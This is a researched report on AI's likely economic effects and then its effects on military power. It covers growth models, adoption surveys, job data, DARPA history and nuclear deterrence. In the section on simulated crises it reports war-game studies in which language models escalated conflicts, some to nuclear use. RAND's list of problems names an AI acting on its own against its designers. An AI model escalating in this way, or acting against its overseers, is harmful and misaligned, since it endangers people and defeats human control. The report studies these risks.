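Y = (sum of Yᵢʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Because σ is less than 1, no amount of one task makes up for too little of another. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

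Suppose σ is 0.5, which makes the arithmetic simple, and machines can do some of ten equally important tasks in unlimited amounts for free.

| Tasks automated | Output, if other workers stay where they are | Output, if freed workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1 of 10 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 5 of 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 of 10 | 10 | 100 |
| All 10 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Most of the gain from automation comes from automating the last few tasks. If half of all work is physical and robots can't do it, then free and unlimited desk work at most quadruples output, and only after all office workers have retrained for physical work. The growth forecast therefore depends on whether robots can do jobs like carpentry, which matters even to someone interested only in software.

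Jones and Tonetti used this model to study American growth since 1950. They found that machines' productivity at a given task had risen at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, total factor productivity (the output that extra labour and capital don't explain) would have grown 87% less by 2023. Automation has thus contributed a great deal to growth, but its benefits have come slowly. A firm switches to a machine when an hour of machine work costs the same as an hour of human work, so the switch saves nothing at first. The benefit comes in later years, as the machine improves while the worker's productivity stays the same.

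They then projected the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. The paper is a preliminary draft, and the two economists got its history of which tasks firms automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

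Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040 but expects at least 30%, mainly because automation could come sooner than Jones allows, so the disagreement is more about AI than about economics. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the wider disagreement between the two groups to weak links, but growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines have taken over the last weak link. An economist who accepted the AI Futures Project's dates and thought robots would soon follow could use the same equations to predict explosive growth within a couple of decades.

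Firms also need time to reorganise. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, treat redesigned procedures, retrained staff and new supplier relationships as a kind of capital that a company must build before it benefits from AI. Taken alone, their price index for AI services suggests wide use in the coming years, but their estimates of how firms combine inputs are less encouraging and are consistent with an economy that has invested too little in reorganising. Hanson's model omits this delay because new capital in it can be used as soon as it is bought.

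People may keep doing some tasks for longer simply because automating them would cost more. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of visual tasks that computers could already do, which found that human labour would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year, a millionfold cut over twenty years. Presumably many of these tasks take up so little of anyone's day that automating them would save almost nothing.

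Considerations like these can lead to very small forecasts. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points. After ten years, productivity would be about 1% higher than without AI on the first estimate and about 7% higher on the second. The estimated gains are small when AI affects few tasks. If AI cuts costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity rises by 0.75%. The share of tasks is the number most likely to be out of date, because AI can do much more now than in 2024. But even five times the share and twice the saving would add only 7.5%, so explosive growth would require something this kind of calculation leaves out, such as machines that build machines or do research.

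### How easily machines replace the remaining work

Most of the disagreement about wages is about the elasticity of substitution between machine work and human work across the economy. A simple example of its effect starts with equal amounts of each, combines them with the weak-links formula, and increases machine work 10,000-fold while the number of people stays the same.

| Elasticity | Output grows | Wages grow | Labour's final share of income |
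|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 4-fold | 99.99% |
| 1 | 100-fold | 100-fold | 50% |
| 2 | 2,550-fold | 50-fold | 1% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 5,000-fold | Not at all | 0.01% |

Workers gain most at the intermediate elasticities of substitution in the table. When the elasticity is low, they receive nearly all income, but total income is small. At an elasticity of 2, they receive only a hundredth of total income but are still 50 times richer. This is how labour's share can fall sharply in Nordhaus's simulation even as wages rise steeply. Wages fail to rise only under perfect substitution, and they fall only if the model includes a further assumption, such as Hanson's diminishing returns.

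*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* makes the same point about an economy that could run without anyone working. People can still earn high wages there as long as their work adds something that machines' work doesn't. *What About the Horses* applies this to the common warning that machines will replace workers as engines replaced horses. Engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses, and horses could not learn to use them. People can use new machines and also own them, so they may spend some of the proceeds on services from other people.

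If enough computing can replicate even a therapist or a musician, Restrepo's ceiling means that no wage can stay above the cost of that computing, however much customers like human company. He thinks this would hold even for therapy, since few patients would turn down a tireless machine with the combined skills of the world's best therapists. Thompson and colleagues consider sport a harder case for this argument, because spectators care that a person is doing it.

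Past data can't settle the value of the elasticity. Nordhaus found that estimates for capital and labour couldn't be reliably distinguished from 1, the dividing line between his two futures. Those estimates also describe machines that could do only some of a worker's tasks. Each new task that AI learns makes it a closer substitute for workers, so the elasticity could rise as AI improves.

### Who owns the machines

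When wages fall behind output, a household's income depends on what it owns. A household in Hanson's 45% economy might start with $90,000 in wages and $10,000 in income from capital, and save enough to keep its share of the world's capital. Its income would fall to about $70,000 after two years, recover to $83,000 after four and reach $160,000 after six. A household that started with $100,000 in wages and owned nothing would have an income of $12,500 after six years.

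Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, built a model in which only capitalists and skilled workers save. Automation increased both growth and inequality in every variant they tried. Restrepo suggests taxing the gains and sharing them through a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. Thompson and colleagues worry that inequality could give the shareholders of AI companies overwhelming political power. Workers' pay might then no longer match what they contribute, and people could come to depend on redistribution for their welfare.

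Most of these models assume competition, under which cheap machine work soon lowers product prices and customers share the gain. Ownership of advanced AI is far more concentrated than they assume. According to Bontadini and colleagues, a handful of firms make most of the world's investment in the underlying AI models. National figures for capital's share of income may therefore reflect those firms more than businesses that use AI.

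Part of the gain already goes to chipmakers. If matching a brain took 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, an hour of brain-equivalent work would cost $32 on average AI chips but about $12 on Google's own, at the price Google pays its manufacturing partners. Google could then profitably replace a $20-an-hour worker with a machine, while most of its customers could not. Competition can narrow such gaps. Gundlach and colleagues saw a sudden fall in the price of mid-range closed models but no similar fall for open models, which anyone may run. They suspect the cause was competition rather than better technology.

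The owners could also lose. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were on course to roughly double that in 2026. They warn that the firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. If AI becomes cheap but competition keeps profits low, shareholders will have paid for machines that mostly benefit the firms' customers.

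## What businesses and workers have seen so far

By late 2026 many firms had started using AI, but few reported much change in what they produced, earned or paid. For an AI system to change a company's profits or payroll, employees have to use it, managers usually have to reorganise work around it, and the time it saves has to turn into extra output or lower costs.

### Who uses AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks roughly 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% said yes, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the share has since reached 25.0%, and that 28.2% expect to use AI within six months.

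Changes in the survey question make it difficult to compare results over longer periods. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% in February 2026. Between those dates, however, the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI used "in producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function. Willison (2026) writes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the survey has called AI "Super Intelligence" since 19 October, following an executive order, and that the new name could confuse some respondents.

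Other surveys give much higher figures because they ask different people about different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms, with 32% of all employees, used AI around the end of 2025. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains that such payment data come from customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending, and that these customers may not be typical firms. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries for Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), and over a third worked for organisations with revenue above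 $1 billion.

| Who was measured | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses | Any function in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Ramp's US customers | Paying for AI in September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Active use, according to an executive | 69% |
| Organisations in McKinsey's survey | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

Few people in these firms use AI every day. In August 2026, Gallup found that 53% of US employees used it at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp) reported a daily share of 13% in February, based on a survey of 23,717 employees.

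In 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's summary of a government working paper. The latest share, however, is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier.

### Reorganising the work

In McKinsey's survey, 44% of respondents said their organisation was extending AI across the whole enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. Nearly a third said their organisation had decided not to buy a piece of software because staff could build it with AI coding tools. About a fifth said the cost of running AI had limited its use.

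Tinkoff and colleagues also looked at "high performers", organisations that credit AI with at least 5% of their operating profit and call its effect significant. About 6% of respondents qualified, the same as the year before. These organisations fundamentally redesign how they work, while most others add AI to existing procedures. This doesn't prove that redesign causes the profit, because well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and profiting from AI.

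Employees describe fairly modest changes. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

### Does AI save time?

Eight in ten of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them more productive. A larger survey of 38,375 American adults in summer 2026, reported in *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the gains are very uneven. It found that 55% of workers did not use AI regularly. A third said AI saved them at least an hour a week, including 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more. That 9% accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

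Even if the 9% saved only eight hours a week and the other 24% only one, the average across all workers would be about an hour, or 2.4% of a 40-hour week. If workers used all of that time to produce more, firms' productivity would be at least 2% higher.

Executives mostly don't see such a gain. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, published in February 2026, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. A 2% gain is easy to miss among a firm's ordinary ups and downs. Workers may also spend the saved time on things that don't increase output, or misjudge how much time they save.

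A 2025 trial by METR found that programmers can misjudge whether AI saves them time. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%.

AI was allowed on randomly chosen tasks, so the difference probably didn't arise because programmers saved AI for harder ones. But the result applies to a few experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang got the opposite result in 2023, when they gave 453 professionals short writing tasks. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. The tasks were self-contained, so there was little existing work for the AI to misunderstand.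 At that rate, somebody who spends a tenth of the week writing would save only 4% of the week.

METR's 2026 follow-up found a low uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. Programmers who expect AI to help are reluctant to join a trial that sometimes forbids it, so randomised trials may become harder to run as the tools improve.

### Profits and AI revenue

In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with at least some of their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. This figure measures opinion, since few firms can calculate what they would have earned without AI. Profit can also stay flat while productivity rises, if competition forces firms to pass the savings on to customers.

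The companies that sell AI have done much better. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue beat forecasts by reaching $100 billion a year in 2026, but it grew from a very low base and is still small compared with the economy. Even if Americans had paid all of it, it would equal 0.3% of US GDP. This takes GDP to be about $33 trillion, based on Lichtenberg's figures, in which US investment in AI hardware has risen by $697 billion since 2022, or 2.1% of GDP.

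Revenue also measures what customers pay, not what they gain. A firm that spends $1 million on an AI trial adds $1 million to AI revenue whether or not the trial works. When a business buys AI to make something else, GDP statistics count the purchase as a cost of that product, so total output rises only if the AI helps the business produce more. If American firms spent $100 billion on AI and gained $200 billion from it, the return would be excellent, but the net gain would be only 0.3% of GDP.

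The same money could have a larger effect on jobs. At $100,000 per worker, $100 billion would pay about a million people, or 0.6% of the roughly 160 million American employees. If AI could do their work for a tenth of the wage, the same spending would cover the work of ten million people. Ruling out large job losses therefore requires employment data, not just revenue figures.

### Jobs

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs that employers attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The count leaves out jobs that disappear when firms stop hiring or don't replace people who leave. It may also include cuts that firms blamed on AI but would have made anyway. The announcements fluctuate a lot from month to month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 AI-related cuts in May and 1,265 in October.

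Goldman's own model accounts for jobs lost in other ways. In June, Goldman estimated that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month, or less than 0.1% of American jobs a year. Construction employment linked to data centres has risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022, though many of these jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

Executives and McKinsey's respondents expect larger effects soon. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that over three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. In McKinsey's survey, 39% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce in the coming year. A year earlier 32% had expected this, but only about half that share now report a reduction.

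Companies could also be delaying AI layoffs until a recession. Goldman forecasts that AI could displace one in 11 workers, and its economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If he is right, a few years of stable employment are weak evidence about AI's long-term effect. But employment would also be stable if AI replaced few workers, so the theory will be hard to test until the next recession.

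The strongest evidence of harm so far concerns young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen compared payroll records across occupations and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to others after generative AI became widespread. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, reports that a Stanford study from August 2026 put the shortfall at about 19%.

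Unlike opinion surveys, payroll records show what happened to real jobs. But occupations were not exposed to AI at random, and something else, such as a slump in technology hiring, may have affected the same jobs at the same time. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard looked for other causes in Danish data. They found a similar decline among young workers, but it was not strongly linked to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI.

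The Danish result makes AI a less likely cause but doesn't rule it out. Firms that use AI might take customers from firms that don't, and both could then hire fewer beginners. It is also unclear why pay in exposed jobs rose while employment of young people fell, a pattern Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) note in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Employers may be choosing a smaller number of experienced workers instead of replacing everybody with AI.

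### The electric factory

Many economists expect AI's effects to come late, as electricity's did. The economic historian Paul David described electricity's slow adoption in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

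Factories had run on a single steam engine, which turned long overhead shafts connected by belts to every machine. Many early adopters replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but left the work unchanged. Bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. They often delayed these changes until their old buildings and equipment wore out. David credited the new motors with about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

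A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is much like a factory that installed an electric motor but kept its steam-age shafts. The comparison fits the reports of time saved but little extra profit. But if redesign raises profits, the share of high performers in McKinsey's survey should grow as firms learn how to do it, and it hasn't so far.

AI also needs less new equipment inside the customer's firm. An office that already has computers can start using it in a day, and about a quarter of American businesses have done so within four years of ChatGPT's release. But the Census survey counts a business as a user if it used AI even once in two weeks. The share of working hours in which people use AI is more comparable to electricity's share of factory power. Karger and colleagues give an estimate of 3.35% of working hours for 2024, which is about the share of factory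 power that electric motors supplied in 1899.

On this measure, the surveyed economists expect AI to spread more slowly than electricity did. Their median forecasts are 10.1% of working hours by 2030 and 40% by 2050. The comparison is rough, because AI can assist with an hour of work without doing much of it.

Electricity is also a success story chosen with hindsight. Many inventions had little effect at first or later. The analogy shows that small effects now are compatible with large effects later, but it can't refute somewho doubts AI. It also can't reliably predict when large effects would arrive, since AI systems are improving much faster than motors did and may help firms with the redesign.

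### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of economic growth and employment. Their final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, and 38 superforecasters. They also surveyed 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted finished it, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and region made little difference.

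Everyone considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030, whether or not firms had adopted it.

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- Moderate: it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- Rapid: it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

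On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. The table shows each group's median forecasts, first across all scenarios and then assuming rapid progress. Growth is the yearly average for 2045 to 2049. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one at the start of 2050, compared with about 62% now.

| Group | Growth, overall | Growth, rapid | Participation, overall | Participation, rapid |
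|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

In the economists' rapid scenario, GDP in 2050 is 25% higher than in their overall forecast. Labour force participation falls by seven percentage points. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about ten million jobs, to AI. Most of the rest reflects an ageing population.

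Economists also gave separate 2050 forecasts for each scenario.

| Economists' median for 2050 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in labour productivity | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 |
| Working hours assisted by AI | 25% | 44.7% | 62% |

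In these forecasts, unemployment hardly changes because most people who lose work to AI leave the labour force, and unemployment figures include only people looking for work.

The growth forecasts are far below the 30% or more that some models predict once machines can do nearly all work. Economists most often attributed this to slow and uneven adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little by 2030, but a weaker one for 2050, because by then firms would have had twenty years to adopt AI that could already do most tasks, and the economists expect it to assist with 62% of working hours. A forecast of 3.5% growth also requires some lasting limit, such as work that machines can't speed up or shortages of energy and chips.

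The medians leave out much of the economists' uncertainty. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full ranges for the rapid scenario and found a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4% by 2050 and about a one-in-seven chance of participation below 45%. Economists disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how capable it would become. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the reverse. Respondents may have interpreted the same scenario differently, which would exaggerate the disagreement about economics. But if the finding is right, the mathematical results of 2026 might not change these forecasts much.

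### If AI research speeds up

In a 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they assumed that AI had outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%.

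The two groups nearly agreed about whether AI could speed up its own development, but they disagreed sharply about the consequences. Both estimated the probability of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap between them remained.

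Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. Superforecasters doubted this, pointing to physical obstacles and to people's ability to intervene. The study had only 18 participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily change with a larger sample. Still, the two groups disagreed, as economists do, about the effects of capable AI.

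### Decisions, relationships and daily life

In April and May 2026, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AI a 35% chance of being a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, by 2040, and a 35% chance of being more important than that. Panelists who had also answered in 2025 raised their estimates slightly, and superforecasters raised theirs more than experts did.

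Members also said how they expected AI to affect life in the United States over the next 20 years.

| Prediction | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

More experts (58.3%) than members of the public (36.9%) expected people to get better at making difficult decisions, while 39% of the public expected people to get worse at it.

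These percentages are harder to score than forecasts of GDP because they are shares of people holding an opinion, not probabilities, and nobody has agreed on how to measure whether a nation has become better at making decisions. Karger and colleagues asked about something pollsters already track, Americans' average satisfaction with life on a scale from 0 to 10, which was 6.72 in 2024. For 2050, economists forecast 6.7 if AI progress is slow and 6.5 if it is rapid, while superforecasters forecast 7.0 in either case.

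## How it could change military power, and why analysts disagree

In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a large programme based on the expectation that computers would soon be able to see, talk and reason. *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the programme, reports that DARPA spent $1,000,417,775.68 on it over the next decade, according to the agency's own accounts.

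### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

The original plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), proposed three military products: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a carrier group's battles. DARPA expected the first five years to cost about $600 million. The products depended on advances in vision, speech and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. These advances required faster computers, which required better chips, so DARPA tried to develop everything at once.

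Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted to pay for general research and see what it made possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted the three products to set the goals for the research. Roland and Shiman think Kahn would never have got the money without Cooper's products, but they find Kahn's view of how research works more realistic.

| Goal | Result by the early 1990s |
|---|---|
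| Self-driving land vehicle | Cancelled, though work continued on a research vehicle, NavLab |
| Pilot's assistant | Cancelled after producing some useful components |
| Naval battle management | Two expert systems that the navy used for planning and analysis |
| Speech and language | Met or exceeded the 1983 goals |
| Vision | No reliable way to turn image data into a coherent picture |
| General-purpose expert systems | Separate methods that nobody managed to combine |

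The hardware did much better than the software. The programme planned machines that would run ten billion instructions a second, or 10,000 MIPS. Home computers had reached that speed by 2009 but still couldn't do what DARPA had wanted. As the programme's AI goals slipped, its managers replaced machine intelligence with fast scientific computing as the aim and turned to building computers that could do a trillion operations a second.

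DART, software for scheduling military transport, was one of the programme's most useful results, though it wasn't in the original plan. It reportedly helped so much in the 1991 Gulf War that it repaid everything the programme had spent on AI. Roland and Shiman repeat this claim without a calculation, so it's hard to know how much to trust it.

They blame the wider failure on trying to schedule inventions that had to work together. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, suggests that many of the goals were premature. Both explanations are plausible. In 1983 a planner would have needed to know how fast computers would improve, and also that problems with computer vision would delay the vehicle while speech recognition went well.

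### Faster decisions

DARPA wanted adaptable machines partly because of a recent embarrassment with a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. The enemy, who had the same radar, sent planes in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar followed the point midway between them until it lost all four. Programmers soon found a solution, but getting new software to the field took several days.

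A force that can adapt within minutes could keep such an opponent off balance. Its commanders could also compare more plans before the situation changed. DART is some evidence that software can help, although moving supplies is more predictable than fighting an enemy who is trying to mislead the software.

Speed can also make mistakes harder to catch. *The Importance of History in Technology and Security Policy Analysis* (Elkus, 2015) cites the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 as an instructive case for automating important decisions. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. A faster computer wouldn't have corrected that error, and the crew would have had less time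 to notice it if they had decided more quickly.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used war games to see how language models might behave if governments relied on them for advice. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model play eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three situations and ran each combination ten times.

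All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. The researchers scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

In another study, Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the experts' teams. The models' responses were broadly similar to the experts', but they could be more aggressive and changed more when the scenario changed.

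In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a test of newer models. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model gave in completely.

These results are a good reason not to let a language model manage a crisis. They are much weaker evidence about how often a model would start a nuclear war, because the researchers chose the situations and the available actions, and the models may have responded as if the exercise were fiction. There have also been too few real nuclear crises to compare the results with. A model that recommends escalation in a game might still be useful for finding flaws in a plan, provided that officials know about this tendency.

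### Larger autonomous forces

Machines that can fight with little supervision would let a country enlarge its forces without recruiting as many people. The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and organise such machines. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Congress has to authorise the new command, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if no law is ready.

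One of the command's aims is to win "the cost exchange", which means making an attack cheaper than the defence against it. Suppose each drone costs $50,000 and the missile that stops it costs $1 million. The attacker can then lose twenty drones for the price of one missile. If the defender finds a way to stop each drone for $10,000, the advantage reverses, and the attacker loses more money by sending more drones.

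Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, where English longbows defeated a larger French army in 1415. Vincent points out that France went on to win the war. A large autonomous force would need factories, fuel and spare parts, so a country with excellent software but little industry could struggle to build one.

Pentagon policy is another limit. It requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that this doesn't require a person to control each shot. Someone may judge the situation and launch a weapon that then operates alone. Senior officials normally review such a weapon before development and again before deployment, but the Pentagon can waive the process in an emergency. Since December 2025, it has had to tell Congress within 30 days of a waiver.

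### Cyber operations, intelligence and weapons research

Jim Mitre, of the research organisation RAND, gave the US Senate an example of how AI might upset the military balance. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he imagined a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million of the world's best programmers. A government with that model might find so many weaknesses in an enemy's networks that it could disable the enemy's ability to retaliate in kind.

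The estimates of brain-equivalent computing give a rough idea of how much hardware a million AI programmers would need. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, they would occupy about two-thirds of the Colossus 2 data centre, and at 10¹⁷ they would need 67 data centres of that size. The real figure depends on the software and could lie outside this range.

AI has improved at hacking contests even faster than forecasters expected, but contest designers plant weaknesses for competitors to find, and a military network may have none that an attacker can reach. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws in their networks. Above all, an attacker can't rehearse on the enemy's real network without risking discovery, so it would struggle to be confident that a strike would disable everything.

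AI appeals to intelligence agencies because it can read far more than any staff of analysts. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy aims to speed up the analysis of foreign military equipment and use the findings to build weapons sooner, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. But reading more doesn't help if the important facts are missing or false. Bruce Pease, who spent 30 years in American intelligence, wrote in The Cipher Brief that he would be watching for machines that could tell a fact from an assertion and notice when expected evidence was absent. These abilities matter most against an enemy who plants documents and hides equipment.

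AI could also speed up weapons design, but design is only part of the work. If design takes two years of a ten-year programme and AI makes it ten times faster, the programme still takes 8.2 years. Engineers still have to build and test an engine before they know whether it works. Analysts expect cyber operations to change sooner than ships or aircraft, partly because software doesn't need a factory.

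### Threats to nuclear retaliation

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. AI might weaken that ability by combining data from many sensors to locate submarines and mobile missiles, or by improving missile defences. In its 1983 plan, DARPA described missile defence as an extreme case in which commanders would have to rely almost completely on automation because events would move so fast.

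The attacker would need to succeed against nearly every weapon. The table assumes that a country has 100 hidden launchers and that the attacker's chance of destroying each one is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even at 99%, the attacker would probably face retaliation. The country under threat could also add launchers, move them more often or use decoys. But the table's results depend on the assumption of independence, and a single failure in the network that carries orders could affect every launcher at once. Communications are therefore a greater worry than the table indicates.

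Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND argued in 2018 that AI could make nuclear war more likely if leaders believed it could find their nuclear weapons, even if it could not. Those leaders might disperse the weapons or prepare to launch them at shorter notice, and an adversary could mistake either step for preparation to attack.

### RAND's five problems

Mitre's testimony sorted the dangers of artificial general intelligence into five problems.

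| Problem | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One country suddenly gains a decisive capability, perhaps in cyber operations |
| Systemic shifts | AI changes the balance between, for example, hiding and finding, or precision and numbers |
| Empowered nonexperts | AI guides more people through the steps of making dangerous weapons |
| Artificial entities | An AI acts on its own, possibly against its designers' intentions |
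| Instability | The race to build AGI raises tension and leads to miscalculation |

NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) records a warning that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, a government that hurries to build a wonder weapon before its rivals adds to instability. Sharing AI widely among allies might help them through a systemic shift but also give nonexperts more chances to misuse it.

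Mitre doesn't give probabilities for any of the five. In his spoken summary, he recommended that the government learn what current systems can do, let its staff experiment with them, and prepare for several contingencies, including a loss of control and a Chinese lead. RAND has been rehearsing some of these contingencies. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one series of exercises in which participants respond to an AI crisis under the direction of a simulated national security adviser.

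### A decisive lead or gradual adoption

Of Mitre's first two problems, a wonder weapon would favour whichever country got it first, while a systemic shift would favour countries that learned to use AI well. In his testimony, Mitre leans towards the second on historical grounds and cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that adopting an innovation matters more than inventing it.

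Horowitz asks how much money an innovation requires and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Expensive innovations spread mainly to rich countries. Those that disrupt careers, training and established ideas spread slowly even among rich countries. For example, Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the United States and Japan went further in building their navies around it.

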